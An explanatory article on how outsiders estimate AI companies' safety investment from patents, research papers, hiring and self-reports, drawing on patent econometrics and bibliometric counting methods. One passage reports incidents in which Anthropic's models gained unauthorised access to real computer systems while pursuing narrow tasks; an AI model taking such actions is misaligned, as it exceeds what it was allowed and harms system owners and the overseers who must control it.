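# Patents, papers and hiring as evidence of how much AI companies invest in safety

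## Safety investment and the records used to estimate it

Safety investment is the staff time, computing power and money that a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) devotes to keeping its systems from doing harm. Staff test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and study how the models work internally. Companies rarely publish how much they invest, so outsiders have to estimate it from public sources, chiefly patents, research papers, staff records and the companies' own statements.

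Outsiders' accounts of AI companies' spending show how little information is available. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, breaks down spending at Anthropic in the United States and at MiniMax and Z.ai in China. It sorts expenses into computing power for research and development (R&D), other computing power, staff, and a remainder. It has no separate category for safety, and for Anthropic it could not separate staff from the rest. Companies' documents often describe safety work without saying how much they invest in it. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a paragraph on "Investments in advanced AI safety R&D" that mentions a laboratory and a competition called the Trusted AI Challenge but gives no budget or headcount. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier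 labs*, a web page of September 2026, starts from the premise that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and gives a few internal figures to partly address this.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The inputs to safety work are staff time, computing power and money. Its outputs are papers, patents and software tools, and the outcome, if it succeeds, is a safer AI system. Outputs are the easiest to observe from outside, so most estimates of a company's effort are based on the papers or patents it produces.

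Even the inputs are hard to combine into one total. A team that reviews evidence and writes policy needs many people and few chips, so its employer will look more committed to safety by headcount than by computing power. Money is the obvious common unit, since the company pays for both, but outsiders seldom see what each team spends on wages or chips. Computing power has drawn attention lately because an auditor could check it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

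A large investment in safety does not guarantee a safe product, partly because returns may diminish. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) measures safety investment by the number of examples, *n*, that a company uses for safety training. Tsoy assumes that the avoidable part of accident costs falls in proportion to 1/*n*^β, where β reflects how easily the AI system learns. If β is one half, the company needs four times as many examples to halve the avoidable costs.

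*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes diminishing returns to safety compute in its model of how a company divides its compute between safety, capabilities research (which aims to make AI systems more able) and customers. Half of the safety learning at the starting allocation needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something by studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. In Gan's main scenario, which takes its risk judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extra safety compute lowers the probability of a catastrophic loss of control from 75 to 51 percent. Both Gan and Tsoy assume these returns and do not measure them, so their models explain why safety may not rise in proportion to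 spending, but do not establish how large the difference is.

Safety work that uses little compute can also achieve a lot. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had the company's Claude model assess the safety of each conversation right after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method caught 94 percent of the high-priority conversations that a stronger checker had flagged. The model already holds the conversation in memory, so each assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output, which would barely show in records of compute use.

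Knowledge also spreads between companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that exploratory research typically has large spillovers, meaning benefits to people who did not pay for it, although much safety research makes only marginal improvements to established techniques. A company that adopts a rival's published method may get a safer model for very little money, in which case its own budget will understate how safe the model is.

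The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has experts review AI companies' practices, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in July 2026. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and to faults in the models' conduct, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The grade and the incidents are compatible, and neither shows how much the company spent. Incident counts are also flawed because a company that searches hard for failures and reports them openly will appear to have more of them.

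### Where the boundary of safety lies

Any estimate of safety investment depends on what counts as safety, and some substantial items are hard to classify. One is training a model to follow instructions. Developers often do this by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This can make a model refuse to help with a crime, but it also makes the model more useful to paying customers.

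Tsoy counts such training as safety investment where it improves properties like refusal. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the opposite rule for company disclosures, under which compute that improves a model's abilities goes under capabilities even if it also makes the model safer. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook section, describes the worry behind such a rule, which is that safety research may unintentionally speed up capabilities. Depending on the rule, the same training run can count entirely toward the safety total or not at all.

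It is unclear whether spending on the security of model weights should count as safety investment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. But they are also trade secrets, so an AI company would pay for some of this protection even if it had no interest in safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the security of model weights among its defences against misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also groups securing research environments with alignment research under a heading about stronger safeguards. Yet Anthropic separated operational security from alignment when it explained its July incidents. An analyst could therefore cite Anthropic's own documents either to include the security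 budget or to leave it out.

Content moderation, the third case, is older than modern AI. Social media companies have long paid for people and software to find and remove harmful posts. AI companies do something similar when they check users' conversations for misuse, as Zhang and colleagues do. This expense tends to grow with the number of customers. If an analyst includes it, a company whose sales double will seem to invest far more in safety, even if its researchers have learned nothing new.

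Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure can show how much these choices matter. They made up the figures to illustrate a format. Capabilities R&D takes 64 percent of compute, non-capabilities R&D 4 percent, and classifiers that look for misuse another 4 percent. Customers, idle chips and customer data that feeds back into training account for the rest. The table applies several boundaries to this imaginary company. Its last row adds an assumption not in the disclosure, that a tenth of capabilities R&D is training models to follow instructions.

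| What the analyst counts as safety | Measured against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | R&D compute only | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Both of these and instruction training | All compute | 14.4% |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, and the company has not moved a single chip.

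The right boundary between safety and capabilities work depends on the purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that would let governments or companies restrict capabilities research. They expect companies to reframe their work to escape the label, so they would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities research pass as something else. That is sensible for a restriction, but using the same definition to estimate safety investment would produce a figure that is too low. A company describing its own safety work, by contrast, has an incentive to count borderline work as safety.

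Charitable pledges mostly fall outside the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes including technical solutions to AI resilience, and that OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and similar aims. A pledge becomes spending only when the money is paid out, possibly over many years, and a literacy programme does not make the company's own systems safer.

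### Responsible AI and frontier safety

Most of what analysts count comes from two research traditions, which study different harms. Responsible AI is research on the ethical, social and legal effects of AI, including fairness, privacy and explainability. An example is checking whether a hiring tool discriminates against women. Frontier safety is research on preventing misuse, loss of control and large accidents involving the most capable models, such as testing whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

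A company can be strong in responsible AI research and do almost no frontier safety research, or the reverse, so a count of responsible AI papers is weak evidence about frontier safety. The two labels also overlap. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) used journal and conference papers and patent citations to gauge companies' engagement with responsible AI, and found it modest compared with their conventional AI research. They define responsible AI broadly enough to include Google DeepMind's work on frontier safety frameworks, which they name as an example. But the papers they counted run from 2010 to 2022, so the count misses the later growth of work on the most capable models.

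The meaning of "safety" varies just as much between economic models. Tsoy's model covers toxic language, unqualified advice and assistance with misconduct, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Gan's model concerns humans losing control of AI, so an estimate that suits one model would be of little use in the other.

### Indicators and their errors

An indicator is something observable that an analyst uses to estimate a quantity that cannot be observed directly. For example, the number of safety papers a company publishes each year is an indicator of its safety investment. Other factors also affect this number, which leads to two kinds of error in the estimate.

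Random error makes some estimates too high and others too low, while bias pushes them all in the same direction. If a program that sorts papers by title sometimes mistakes a safety paper for an ordinary one, and makes the opposite mistake about as often, the errors will largely cancel over a few thousand papers. But if a company keeps half its safety research secret, a count of its papers will miss that half however many years the count covers. More data reduces random error but not bias, and it can make a biased estimate more misleading by making it look precise.

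How much a bias distorts an estimate depends on whether the analyst wants a level, a share or a trend. A level is an absolute amount, such as dollars or full-time staff in a year. A share is safety's part of some total, and a trend is the change in a level or a share over time. Levels are the hardest to estimate from papers, because the analyst must know how much effort stands behind each paper and what fraction of its research the company publishes. Estimating a share takes less information, because these unknowns cancel if safety and capabilities research yield the same number of papers per unit of effort and the company publishes the same fraction of each.

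Suppose a company puts 10 percent of its research effort into safety and the rest into capabilities, and publishes 80 percent of its results in both fields. Safety will make up 10 percent of its papers, matching its share of the effort. If the company then becomes secretive about capabilities and publishes only 20 percent of that work, safety will make up 8 of every 26 papers, or 31 percent, even though the company is doing no more safety research. This false trend comes from the change in publication bias, since a steady bias would have left the trend intact.

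The amount of compute a company spends on safety can also change while its share stays the same, even if the data are correct. In Gan's scenario, a company's total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share for safety is twice as much compute after half a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a figure Anthropic released for safety's share of its R&D compute in one week. Readers would need the total to calculate the amount of safety compute, and a figure for at least one other week to see a trend.

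### The records and the people who rely on them

Patents are public, list dates and owners, and go back decades. Economists have long used patent counts to infer research spending. But a company seeks a patent when it wants legal control over an invention, which is a commercial decision as well as a technical one.

Research papers usually list their authors' employers, so a company's research can be measured by counting its publications, authors and citations, a method called bibliometrics. Staff records, such as job advertisements, professional profiles and news of departures, come closer than papers to showing what a company invests, although a job title may describe a person's work poorly.

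A self-report is a company's own statement of its safety effort, made voluntarily, in a survey response or in a legal filing. It can draw on internal records that outsiders don't have, but the company chooses what to include unless a law or an auditor requires otherwise. In the foreword to Anthropic's voluntary *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that the company has made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

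Forecasters need these estimates as inputs to their models. Gan assumes a starting safety share of 5 percent of all compute and cites Anthropic's one-week figure as the nearest real evidence, although that figure is a share of research compute alone. Regulators have a more direct need, because they can't enforce a rule about how companies divide their compute unless someone can check the division. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report the split between AI R&D, safety R&D and customers, and that outside auditors verify it. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see follows the reported split and that the company has no compute they can't see.

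Investors have begun to face the question too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. A prospective shareholder may reasonably want to know what that balance costs each year, which is a question about the level of spending. Someone choosing between job offers has less use for a company-wide total than for knowing whether the safety team is growing or shrinking, and whether a post with "safety" in its title would involve safety work.

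## How economists infer research spending from patents

Economists once had little data on how much companies spent on research, just as outsiders today have little data on how much AI companies spend on safety. The United States had no general statistics on R&D spending before the late 1950s, and most companies did not publish their own figures until 1972. But patents were public, because a patent's owner must describe the invention openly in return for the right to stop others from making or using it for a fixed number of years.

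In the 1950s, the economist Jacob Schmookler hoped that patent counts would explain the growing efficiency of the American economy. The correlation was weak, and he came to treat patents as a measure of the effort that goes into invention. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, recounts this change of mind and reviews the research that followed. Three decades later, Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho (2021), in *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics*, still call the uses and limitations of patent statistics a core issue. Schmookler's second interpretation is the useful one for estimating safety investment, because investment is a form of effort.

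### The knowledge production function

The standard model has two steps. A company spends money on research, which adds to its stock of economically valuable knowledge, and some of the new knowledge then leads to patents. Outsiders can observe the spending, if the company reports it, and the patents, but nobody can observe the knowledge in between. Pakes and Griliches (1984), in *Patents and R&D at the Firm Level*, call the step from spending to knowledge the knowledge production function. With slightly simplified notation, their equations for one company in one year are:

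*k* = *a* + *bt* + θ₀*r*₀ + θ₁*r*₁ + … + θ₅*r*₅ + *u*

*p* = *c* + *dt* + β*k* + *v*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *k* | Logarithm of the knowledge the company gained that year |
| *r*₀, *r*₁ … *r*₅ | Logarithm of R&D spending in the current year, the year before, and so on back five years |
| θ₀ … θ₅ | How strongly each of those years' spending affects this year's new knowledge |
| *a* | The company's lasting research productivity |
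| *t* | The year |
| *b* | The yearly trend in research productivity |
| *u* | Luck, and influences on knowledge other than formal R&D |
| *p* | Logarithm of the number of patents the company applied for that year |
| β | The percentage rise in patents when new knowledge rises by 1 percent |
| *c* | The company's lasting readiness to patent |
| *d* | The yearly trend in readiness to patent |
| *v* | Yearly ups and downs in patenting that have nothing to do with knowledge |

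Because spending, knowledge and patents all enter as logarithms, the equations link percentage changes rather than absolute amounts. Substituting the first equation into the second removes the unobservable *k*:

*p* = (*c* + β*a*) + (*d* + β*b*)*t* + *w*₀*r*₀ + … + *w*₅*r*₅ + (*v* + β*u*)

Here each *w* is β times the matching θ. An analyst who has both patent counts and R&D figures can fit this equation, but the fit gives only one number for each bracket, which the analyst can't separate into its parts. A company with unusually productive laboratories (a high *a*) therefore looks the same as one that patents unusually readily (a high *c*).

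Pakes and Griliches found that, outside the drug industry, patents for a given amount of research fell by about 4 percent a year between 1968 and 1975. Companies might have become less willing to patent, or their research might have become less productive. The patent equation could not separate these two explanations, and it would have the same limitation if an AI company's safety patents were falling.

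A more practical difficulty is that zero has no logarithm. Pakes and Griliches needed a workaround for the 3 percent of their observations in which a company had no patents, and they wondered whether the logarithmic form suited companies with very few. Patent counts for a single research field within one company will often be zero or close to it.

### How closely patents follow spending

Pakes and Griliches fitted the equation to 121 American companies over eight years. These were mostly large firms that had chosen to report their R&D spending in the 1960s, with drug and chemical companies overrepresented. On average across seven industries, differences in R&D accounted for about 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of patents. But when they looked only at changes within each company over time, R&D accounted for just 20 to 25 percent. By industry, that share ranged from 11 percent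 in general machinery to 52 percent in computing and office machinery.

Later work gave similar results. Griliches puts the median R², the share of variation in patents that R&D accounts for, at about 0.9 between firms and 0.3 within a firm over time. The fit between firms persists after dividing both patents and R&D by the company's assets, so company size alone doesn't explain it. Among companies spending more than $2 million a year on R&D, patents rose roughly in proportion to spending. So if one such company has ten times as many patents as another in the same industry, it probably spends much more on research.

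Pakes and Griliches treated these fits as a lower bound on how well patents indicate knowledge. A laboratory that has a lucky year gains more knowledge and more patents for the same money, which weakens the link between patents and spending but not the link between patents and knowledge. For someone estimating investment, that luck is error, so the lower bound is no reason to think that patents track spending better than these fits suggest.

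How to count patents also depends on what the count is meant to estimate. Some analysts weight each patent by the number of later patents that cite it, to give important inventions more credit. Griliches describes a study of CT scanners by Manuel Trajtenberg, in which citation-weighted counts tracked the scanners' benefits to users more closely, while plain counts tracked the manufacturers' R&D spending more closely. An estimate of research effort should therefore start from plain counts, even though they give a trivial patent the same weight as a major one.

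The fit within one company is so much weaker partly because the signal is smaller. More than 90 percent of the variance in patents in the 1984 sample came from differences between companies, whose research budgets can differ a hundredfold. One company's budget may change by only a few percent a year, so random variation that hardly affects comparisons between companies can obscure the effect of that change. Griliches cites an estimate by Pakes that noise accounts for about 25 percent of the differences in patent applications between companies and about 95 percent of the fluctuations within a company.

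Companies tend to apply for patents early in a project, but most R&D money goes into development, the later work of turning an invention into a finished product. R&D spending may therefore jump when an existing project reaches development, without leading to new patents. Something similar could happen if an AI company spends heavily on computing power to apply a known safety method to a much larger model.

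Pakes and Griliches could not tell whether the remaining noise came from luck in research, from companies patenting different fractions of their inventions in different years, or from errors in the reported figures.

### Reading one company's yearly record

These results make it hard to infer much from a year's change in one company's patents. Suppose a company applies for 20 patents one year and 26 the next, a rise of 30 percent. If patents arrive independently of one another, as in the Poisson distribution that economists often use for such counts, a company with constant research effort will still see a rise of six or more about one time in five.

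A rise in a company's patents implies a much smaller rise in its R&D spending, because most such movements in patents are noise. Griliches reports that when economists predict changes in a firm's R&D from changes in its patents, the coefficient is only 0.1 to 0.2. On that evidence, the best guess after a 30 percent rise in patents is that R&D grew some 3 to 5 percent more than it would otherwise have done. Running the equation backwards gives a far larger estimate. In the 1984 results the *w* coefficients add up to about 0.61, so a company that raises its R&D by 10 percent and keeps it there can expect about 6 percent more patents, most of them in the first year. Inverting that relationship would turn a 30 percent rise in patents into a 54 percent rise in spending, because it wrongly treats the whole rise in patents as a response to spending.

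Griliches argues that a sudden burst of applications from one firm is a fairly sure sign that something has changed the value of its research programme, while smaller movements are not very informative. Adding up several years' patents reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for slow drift in the number of patents that a given amount of R&D produces. In national data for 1954 to 1987, Griliches found that this number fell by 1 to 2 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, a company that held its research effort constant for a decade would end up with about 18 percent fewer patents a year than when it started.

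Some changes in patent counts have causes outside the company. The number of patents granted in the United States fell in the 1970s, though applications barely fell. Griliches attributes the drop almost entirely to the Patent Office, which had fewer examiners and in 1979 lacked the budget to print patents it had already approved. Some observers had taken the drop as evidence that American inventiveness was declining.

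Counting patents by application date avoids most of this problem, but it leaves the latest years incomplete if the analyst can see only granted patents. Pakes and Griliches had data on grants up to 1978 but ended their analysis at 1975, because it took about four years for more than 96 percent of the successful applications filed in a given year to be granted. With the same delay, an analyst working in late 2026 would have nearly complete counts only up to 2022. A decline in the final years of a chart of granted patents may therefore only reflect applications still awaiting a decision.

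### Propensity to patent

Even a perfect count of a company's patents would not show how readily it patents what it discovers. Propensity to patent is the number of patents a company seeks per patentable research result. A company that keeps most of its inventions secret has a low propensity, however good its research. Some economists, including Griliches, use the same term for patents per dollar of R&D, but that ratio also depends on how many results each dollar yields.

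The best-known evidence on why the propensity to patent varies comes from *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, published in 2000 by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh. In 1994 they asked managers of 1,478 R&D laboratories in American manufacturing what percentage of their recent innovations each method of protection had been effective for. For new products, the answers averaged about 53 percent for lead time (reaching the market first), 51 percent for secrecy and 35 percent for patents. For new production processes, which are easier to hide from competitors, the averages were about 51 percent for secrecy and 23 percent for patents.

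Managers said they avoided patenting because an application discloses information to competitors, who can often design a legal alternative. Companies that did patent had motives besides protecting the invention, such as blocking rivals' patents, strengthening their position in negotiations and discouraging lawsuits. So a company that expects a legal dispute may apply for more patents without any change in its research.

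The survey covered manufacturers, so its percentages should not be applied directly to companies that develop AI models. But the general pattern seems to have lasted. In *Innovation and Appropriability*, Mezzanotti and Simcoe studied a nationally representative sample of American firms between 2008 and 2015. On average, firms still rated ordinary invention patents as less important than other forms of protection. Few firms had patents, but those that did accounted for the overwhelming share of R&D. Having no patents is therefore some evidence that a firm does little research if it could be any firm in the economy, including a restaurant or a haulier. It is much weaker evidence about a company already known to run a research laboratory.

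Differences in companies' propensity to patent can distort comparisons of their research spending. Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on research and each obtain 200 patentable results. If the first seeks patents on 10 percent of its results and the second on 50 percent, the second seeks patents on five times as many results, even though both spent the same amount.

| | Company A | Company B |
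|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $100 million | $100 million |
| Patentable results | 200 | 200 |
| Propensity to patent | 10% | 50% |
| Patents | 20 | 100 |
| Spending estimated from patents | $33 million | $167 million |

In the last row, the analyst knows the two companies' combined spending and divides it by their 120 patents to get about $1.7 million per patent. The resulting estimates add up to the correct total, but the estimate for each company is badly wrong. If company A later adopts company B's policy, its patent count will jump from 20 to 100, and the analyst will mistake this for a fivefold expansion of research.

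Economists have tried to explain why industries differ in patents per R&D dollar by using a Yale survey in which managers rated how well patents protected their innovations. Griliches reports that these ratings largely failed to explain the differences. The drug industry rated patents highest, yet it had far fewer patents per dollar than the paper industry, where managers rated them slightly below average. Strong protection encourages drug companies to do more research as well as to patent more, so the ratio of patents to research spending can rise or fall. For the same reason, asking AI companies how much they value patents would not produce a reliable factor for converting their patent counts into research spending.

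Company size complicates the correction further. Small firms in Griliches's data had many more patents per R&D dollar than large ones. He suggests that small firms do more informal research that never appears in the accounts, and that patents may be their main hope of success. The small firms in his sample were also unusual, because all of them had been successful enough to have publicly traded shares. Mezzanotti and Simcoe find that larger firms protect their intellectual property much more extensively, and that differences in the type of research do not easily explain why. These findings are compatible, because a large firm can hold many patents and still have few per R&D dollar, but they are little help in comparing a start-up with an established technology company.

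### When patents could reveal the safety share

As with papers, a share is easier to estimate than a level, because a company-wide policy of secrecy lowers the counts of safety patents and other patents together. For each kind of research, the number of patents equals spending, times patentable results per dollar, times patents per result. Dividing the expression for safety by the expression for all other research gives:

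safety patents ÷ other patents = ρ × (safety spending ÷ other spending)

The factor ρ is the number of patents per dollar of safety research divided by the number per dollar of other research. If the two kinds of research are equally productive and the company patents their results equally readily, or if differences in these two respects happen to cancel, ρ is 1 and safety's share of the patents equals its share of the spending. Otherwise the analyst has to know ρ, and a moderate error in it changes the estimate of safety's share of spending a great deal. The table shows what follows if 5 of a company's 100 research patents concern safety.

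| ρ | Safety's share of research spending |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 1/5 | 20.8% |

There is good reason to doubt that ρ is 1, because patents cover new devices and processes, and much safety work produces neither. A team that spends six months testing a model for dangerous abilities may finish with a report and a decision to delay the release. The same money spent making the model faster could well lead to a patentable technique. That would put ρ below 1 and make the patent share too low. But a company might readily patent a filter that blocks harmful requests, because it is a product feature. The direction of the error therefore depends on the mix of safety work, which may change from year to year.

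The calculation also assumes that patents rise in proportion to spending. Griliches found this to be roughly true across larger firms, but estimates that follow one firm over time are lower. If the 1984 figure of 0.61 applied separately to each kind of research, a small safety programme would produce more patents relative to its spending than a large one. In that case, 5 safety patents in 100 would imply a spending share of only 0.8 percent, even if safety and other research were otherwise identical. Griliches suspects that data errors make the estimates within firms too low, so the distortion may be smaller.

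Estimating safety spending from patents first requires deciding which patents concern safety. Patent offices classify inventions by technical function to help examiners search for earlier inventions, and these classes often don't match the purposes that economists want to study. One American subclass contained both a water pistol and a dispenser for holy water. In the 1970s, an official scheme for matching patent classes to industries seemed to show rapid growth in Japanese aircraft patents, although Japan had only a rudimentary aircraft industry. The scheme counted one class of engines under both cars and aircraft, and nearly all the Japanese engines were for cars. Similarly, if a class of AI patents covers methods for making models safer and methods for making them more capable, counting the whole class as safety could greatly overstate a company's safety work.

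Outsiders could calculate ρ for a given year from a company's accounts if the accounts divided research spending into safety and other work in the same way as the patent count. They could then apply that value to other years as long as the company's mix of research and its patenting policy stayed much the same.

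## How safety papers are counted

Research papers can describe safety work that a company could not patent, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, and they usually appear sooner than granted patents. To make an estimate for one company from papers, an analyst chooses which publications to search, decides which papers concern safety, matches authors to companies, divides the credit for joint papers and picks a total to compare the result with. Each step allows more than one reasonable choice, and some choices change the estimate severalfold.

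*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, shows most of these steps in one project, the AI Safety Research Tracker. The tracker covers all 55,794 papers, regardless of who wrote them, accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its compilers classified 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

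| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

### Choosing the sources

Conference papers are easy to count because conferences publish complete lists of the papers they accept. But these three conferences reject 70 to 80 percent of submissions, and much safety work is never submitted to them. The tracker's compilers warn that they miss workshop papers, reports, blog posts and preprints (papers researchers post online before peer review). They regard their figures as a record of how safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a study of the whole safety field.

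The tracker's 2,328 safety papers include only nine on control (limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could do), five on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior), three on biological risk and two on AI welfare. A company could employ a large control team and still have almost no control papers in this count.

Safety papers can also be found by following citations. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader used Anthropic's Claude model to help find about 350 safety papers, then collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, far more than the tracker. However, it favours work related to the starting papers and under-represents blog posts and anything else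 without a copy on arXiv, the largest preprint server, so it can undercount the work of a company that publishes much of its research on its own website.

Commercial databases cover journals as well as conferences, and Ahmed and colleagues used one, Scopus, for their study of responsible AI. But Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the usual databases omitted or inaccurately recorded papers from two major AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, so they downloaded 20,549 papers from the conferences' websites.

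The sources also have to stay the same from year to year. The tracker's 2026 row does not include NeurIPS, which takes place late in the year, so the rise from 744 to 999 safety papers understates the growth. The omission has less effect on the share of papers that are about safety, because that share is similar at all three conferences.

### Deciding which papers are about safety

The tracker's compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort every paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and rated on a seven-point scale how centrally the paper addressed safety.

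The largest topic is interpretability, the study of how models work internally, with 657 papers. Excluding them as ordinary science would lower safety's share over the whole period from 4.2 to 3.0 percent. Excluding the 457 papers on alignment training as well, because such training also makes products more useful, would lower it to 2.2 percent.

Broader definitions give much larger numbers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a broad definition for its Research Almanac. *How we define AI safety* says it covers research on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, including work on bias and on robustness to noisy data. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author and puts them at 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.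 The tracker has 585 safety papers for the same six years. Part of the gap is because ETO searches far more than the tracker's three conferences.

The definition can change the trend as well as the level. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 992 responsible AI papers at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29 percent. The number of safety papers in the tracker rose by 266 percent between the same two years. The two projects may cover different conferences, but they also define their subjects differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes privacy, fairness and environmental sustainability in responsible AI, while ETO leaves out most research on privacy in machine learning. A small field such as safety can grow very fast even if the broader field of responsible AI grows slowly.

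Another approach is to judge a paper by why it was written. The older *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* concerned transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. One of its compilers described some well-regarded papers by the researcher Dan Hendrycks as borderline, because such work would exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Applied to companies, this test would exclude much work that protects users and also benefits the business.

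Analysts have to apply their definition to thousands of papers. Searching for keywords takes little effort but tends to overcount. For example, Ahmed and colleagues note that a search for "fairness" would label a paper on "proportional fairness in WiFi networks" as responsible AI. For their main analysis, they trained two programs on 7,355 labelled papers, 930 of them on responsible AI. One program scored abstracts, and the other scored titles and the names of journals or conferences. A paper counted as responsible AI if its combined score, weighted 70 percent to the first program and 30 percent to the second, exceeded one half. In a manual check of 500 papers, 92.4 percent were correctly classified. A keyword search and a language model both reproduced the main comparison between industry and universities, so that comparison does not depend on the sorting method.

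Accuracy can overstate how well a program identifies safety papers when they are rare, because a program that never labelled anything as safety would still be right about most papers. The program that Ahmed and colleagues chose for abstracts was 99.3 percent accurate in testing, but its F1 score was only 0.88. The F1 score combines the fraction of flagged papers that belong in the category with the fraction of papers in the category that the program finds.

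False positives also distort trends. Suppose a classifier finds every safety paper but wrongly flags one in 200 of the others. If the true counts were 9 in 2019 and 999 in 2026, it would flag about 22 and 1,054. Safety papers' share of the total would seem to have grown about elevenfold instead of 25-fold.

Misclassifying ordinary papers as safety papers at a constant rate could explain little of the rise in the tracker's counts. Even if all nine papers counted in 2019 were mistakes, that would be one error per 300 papers, and the same rate would account for only about 40 of the 999 counted in 2026. A rising error rate could explain more of the increase. If safety has become fashionable and more authors mention it in their abstracts, a model that classifies papers using only titles and abstracts may misclassify more ordinary papers.

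### Matching authors to companies

Authors write their employers' names in many ways. Yamauchi and Katsurai extracted 25,581 different affiliation strings from the papers they studied, with separate entries for variants such as "EECS Department, University of California, Berkeley". Software matched 22,408 of the strings to 2,648 institutions in a public registry. To sort the rest into universities and companies, the researchers compared three automatic methods. Four people then looked up the 1,842 institutions on which the methods disagreed, which took about 35 hours.

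An analyst must also decide which research groups to count as one company. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's ranking of papers written jointly by companies and universities, Microsoft Research Asia comes first with 612, Alibaba second with 544 and the rest of Microsoft third with 407. Counting Microsoft as one company would give it up to 1,019 papers, nearly twice Alibaba's total. Mergers also complicate comparisons over time. Google combined its Brain research team with DeepMind in 2023, so a yearly count for "Google DeepMind" will jump that year unless the analyst includes Brain's earlier papers.

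Some studies fix the list of companies in advance. Ahmed and colleagues took the 1,771 companies that held at least one American AI patent, so their data leave out any company that published safety research but held no such patent. The tracker uses a hand-picked list of safety organisations and funders. Its compilers searched for these names on each paper's first page and at the start of the acknowledgements, then had a language model check each match. They estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations.

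Deciding how to count fellowship papers is also a judgement call. The tracker credits a fellowship programme as a paper's host even if the authors mention it only in the acknowledgements. This rule captures papers from the Anthropic Fellows programme that a search of authors' affiliations could miss. It helps in estimating investment because a company can pay for research by people who are not on its staff.

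### Dividing the credit

Full counting credits a whole paper to every organisation named on it. By this method, the tracker lists 107 safety papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. If the compilers credit only the organisation that led the work, Google DeepMind's total falls to 42, because its researchers often contribute to papers led by people elsewhere.

Fractional counting divides the credit for each paper. In the author-weighted version, a company's total is:

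*F* = Σ (*a*ₚ ÷ *n*ₚ)

Here *a*ₚ is the number of company authors on paper *p*, *n*ₚ is its total number of authors, and Σ means adding up the results for every paper. If a paper has one company author and four university authors, the company gets 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2 of a paper, and the universities share the other 0.8. An author with two employers can count as half an author for each, so if the company author in this example also held a university post, the company's credit would fall to 0.1.

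| Method | Company's credit for the five-author paper |
|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.2 |
| Fractional, by organisation, if the four academics share one university | 0.5 |
| Fractional, by organisation, if they come from four universities | 0.2 |
| Lead organisation only, if a university led the work | 0 |
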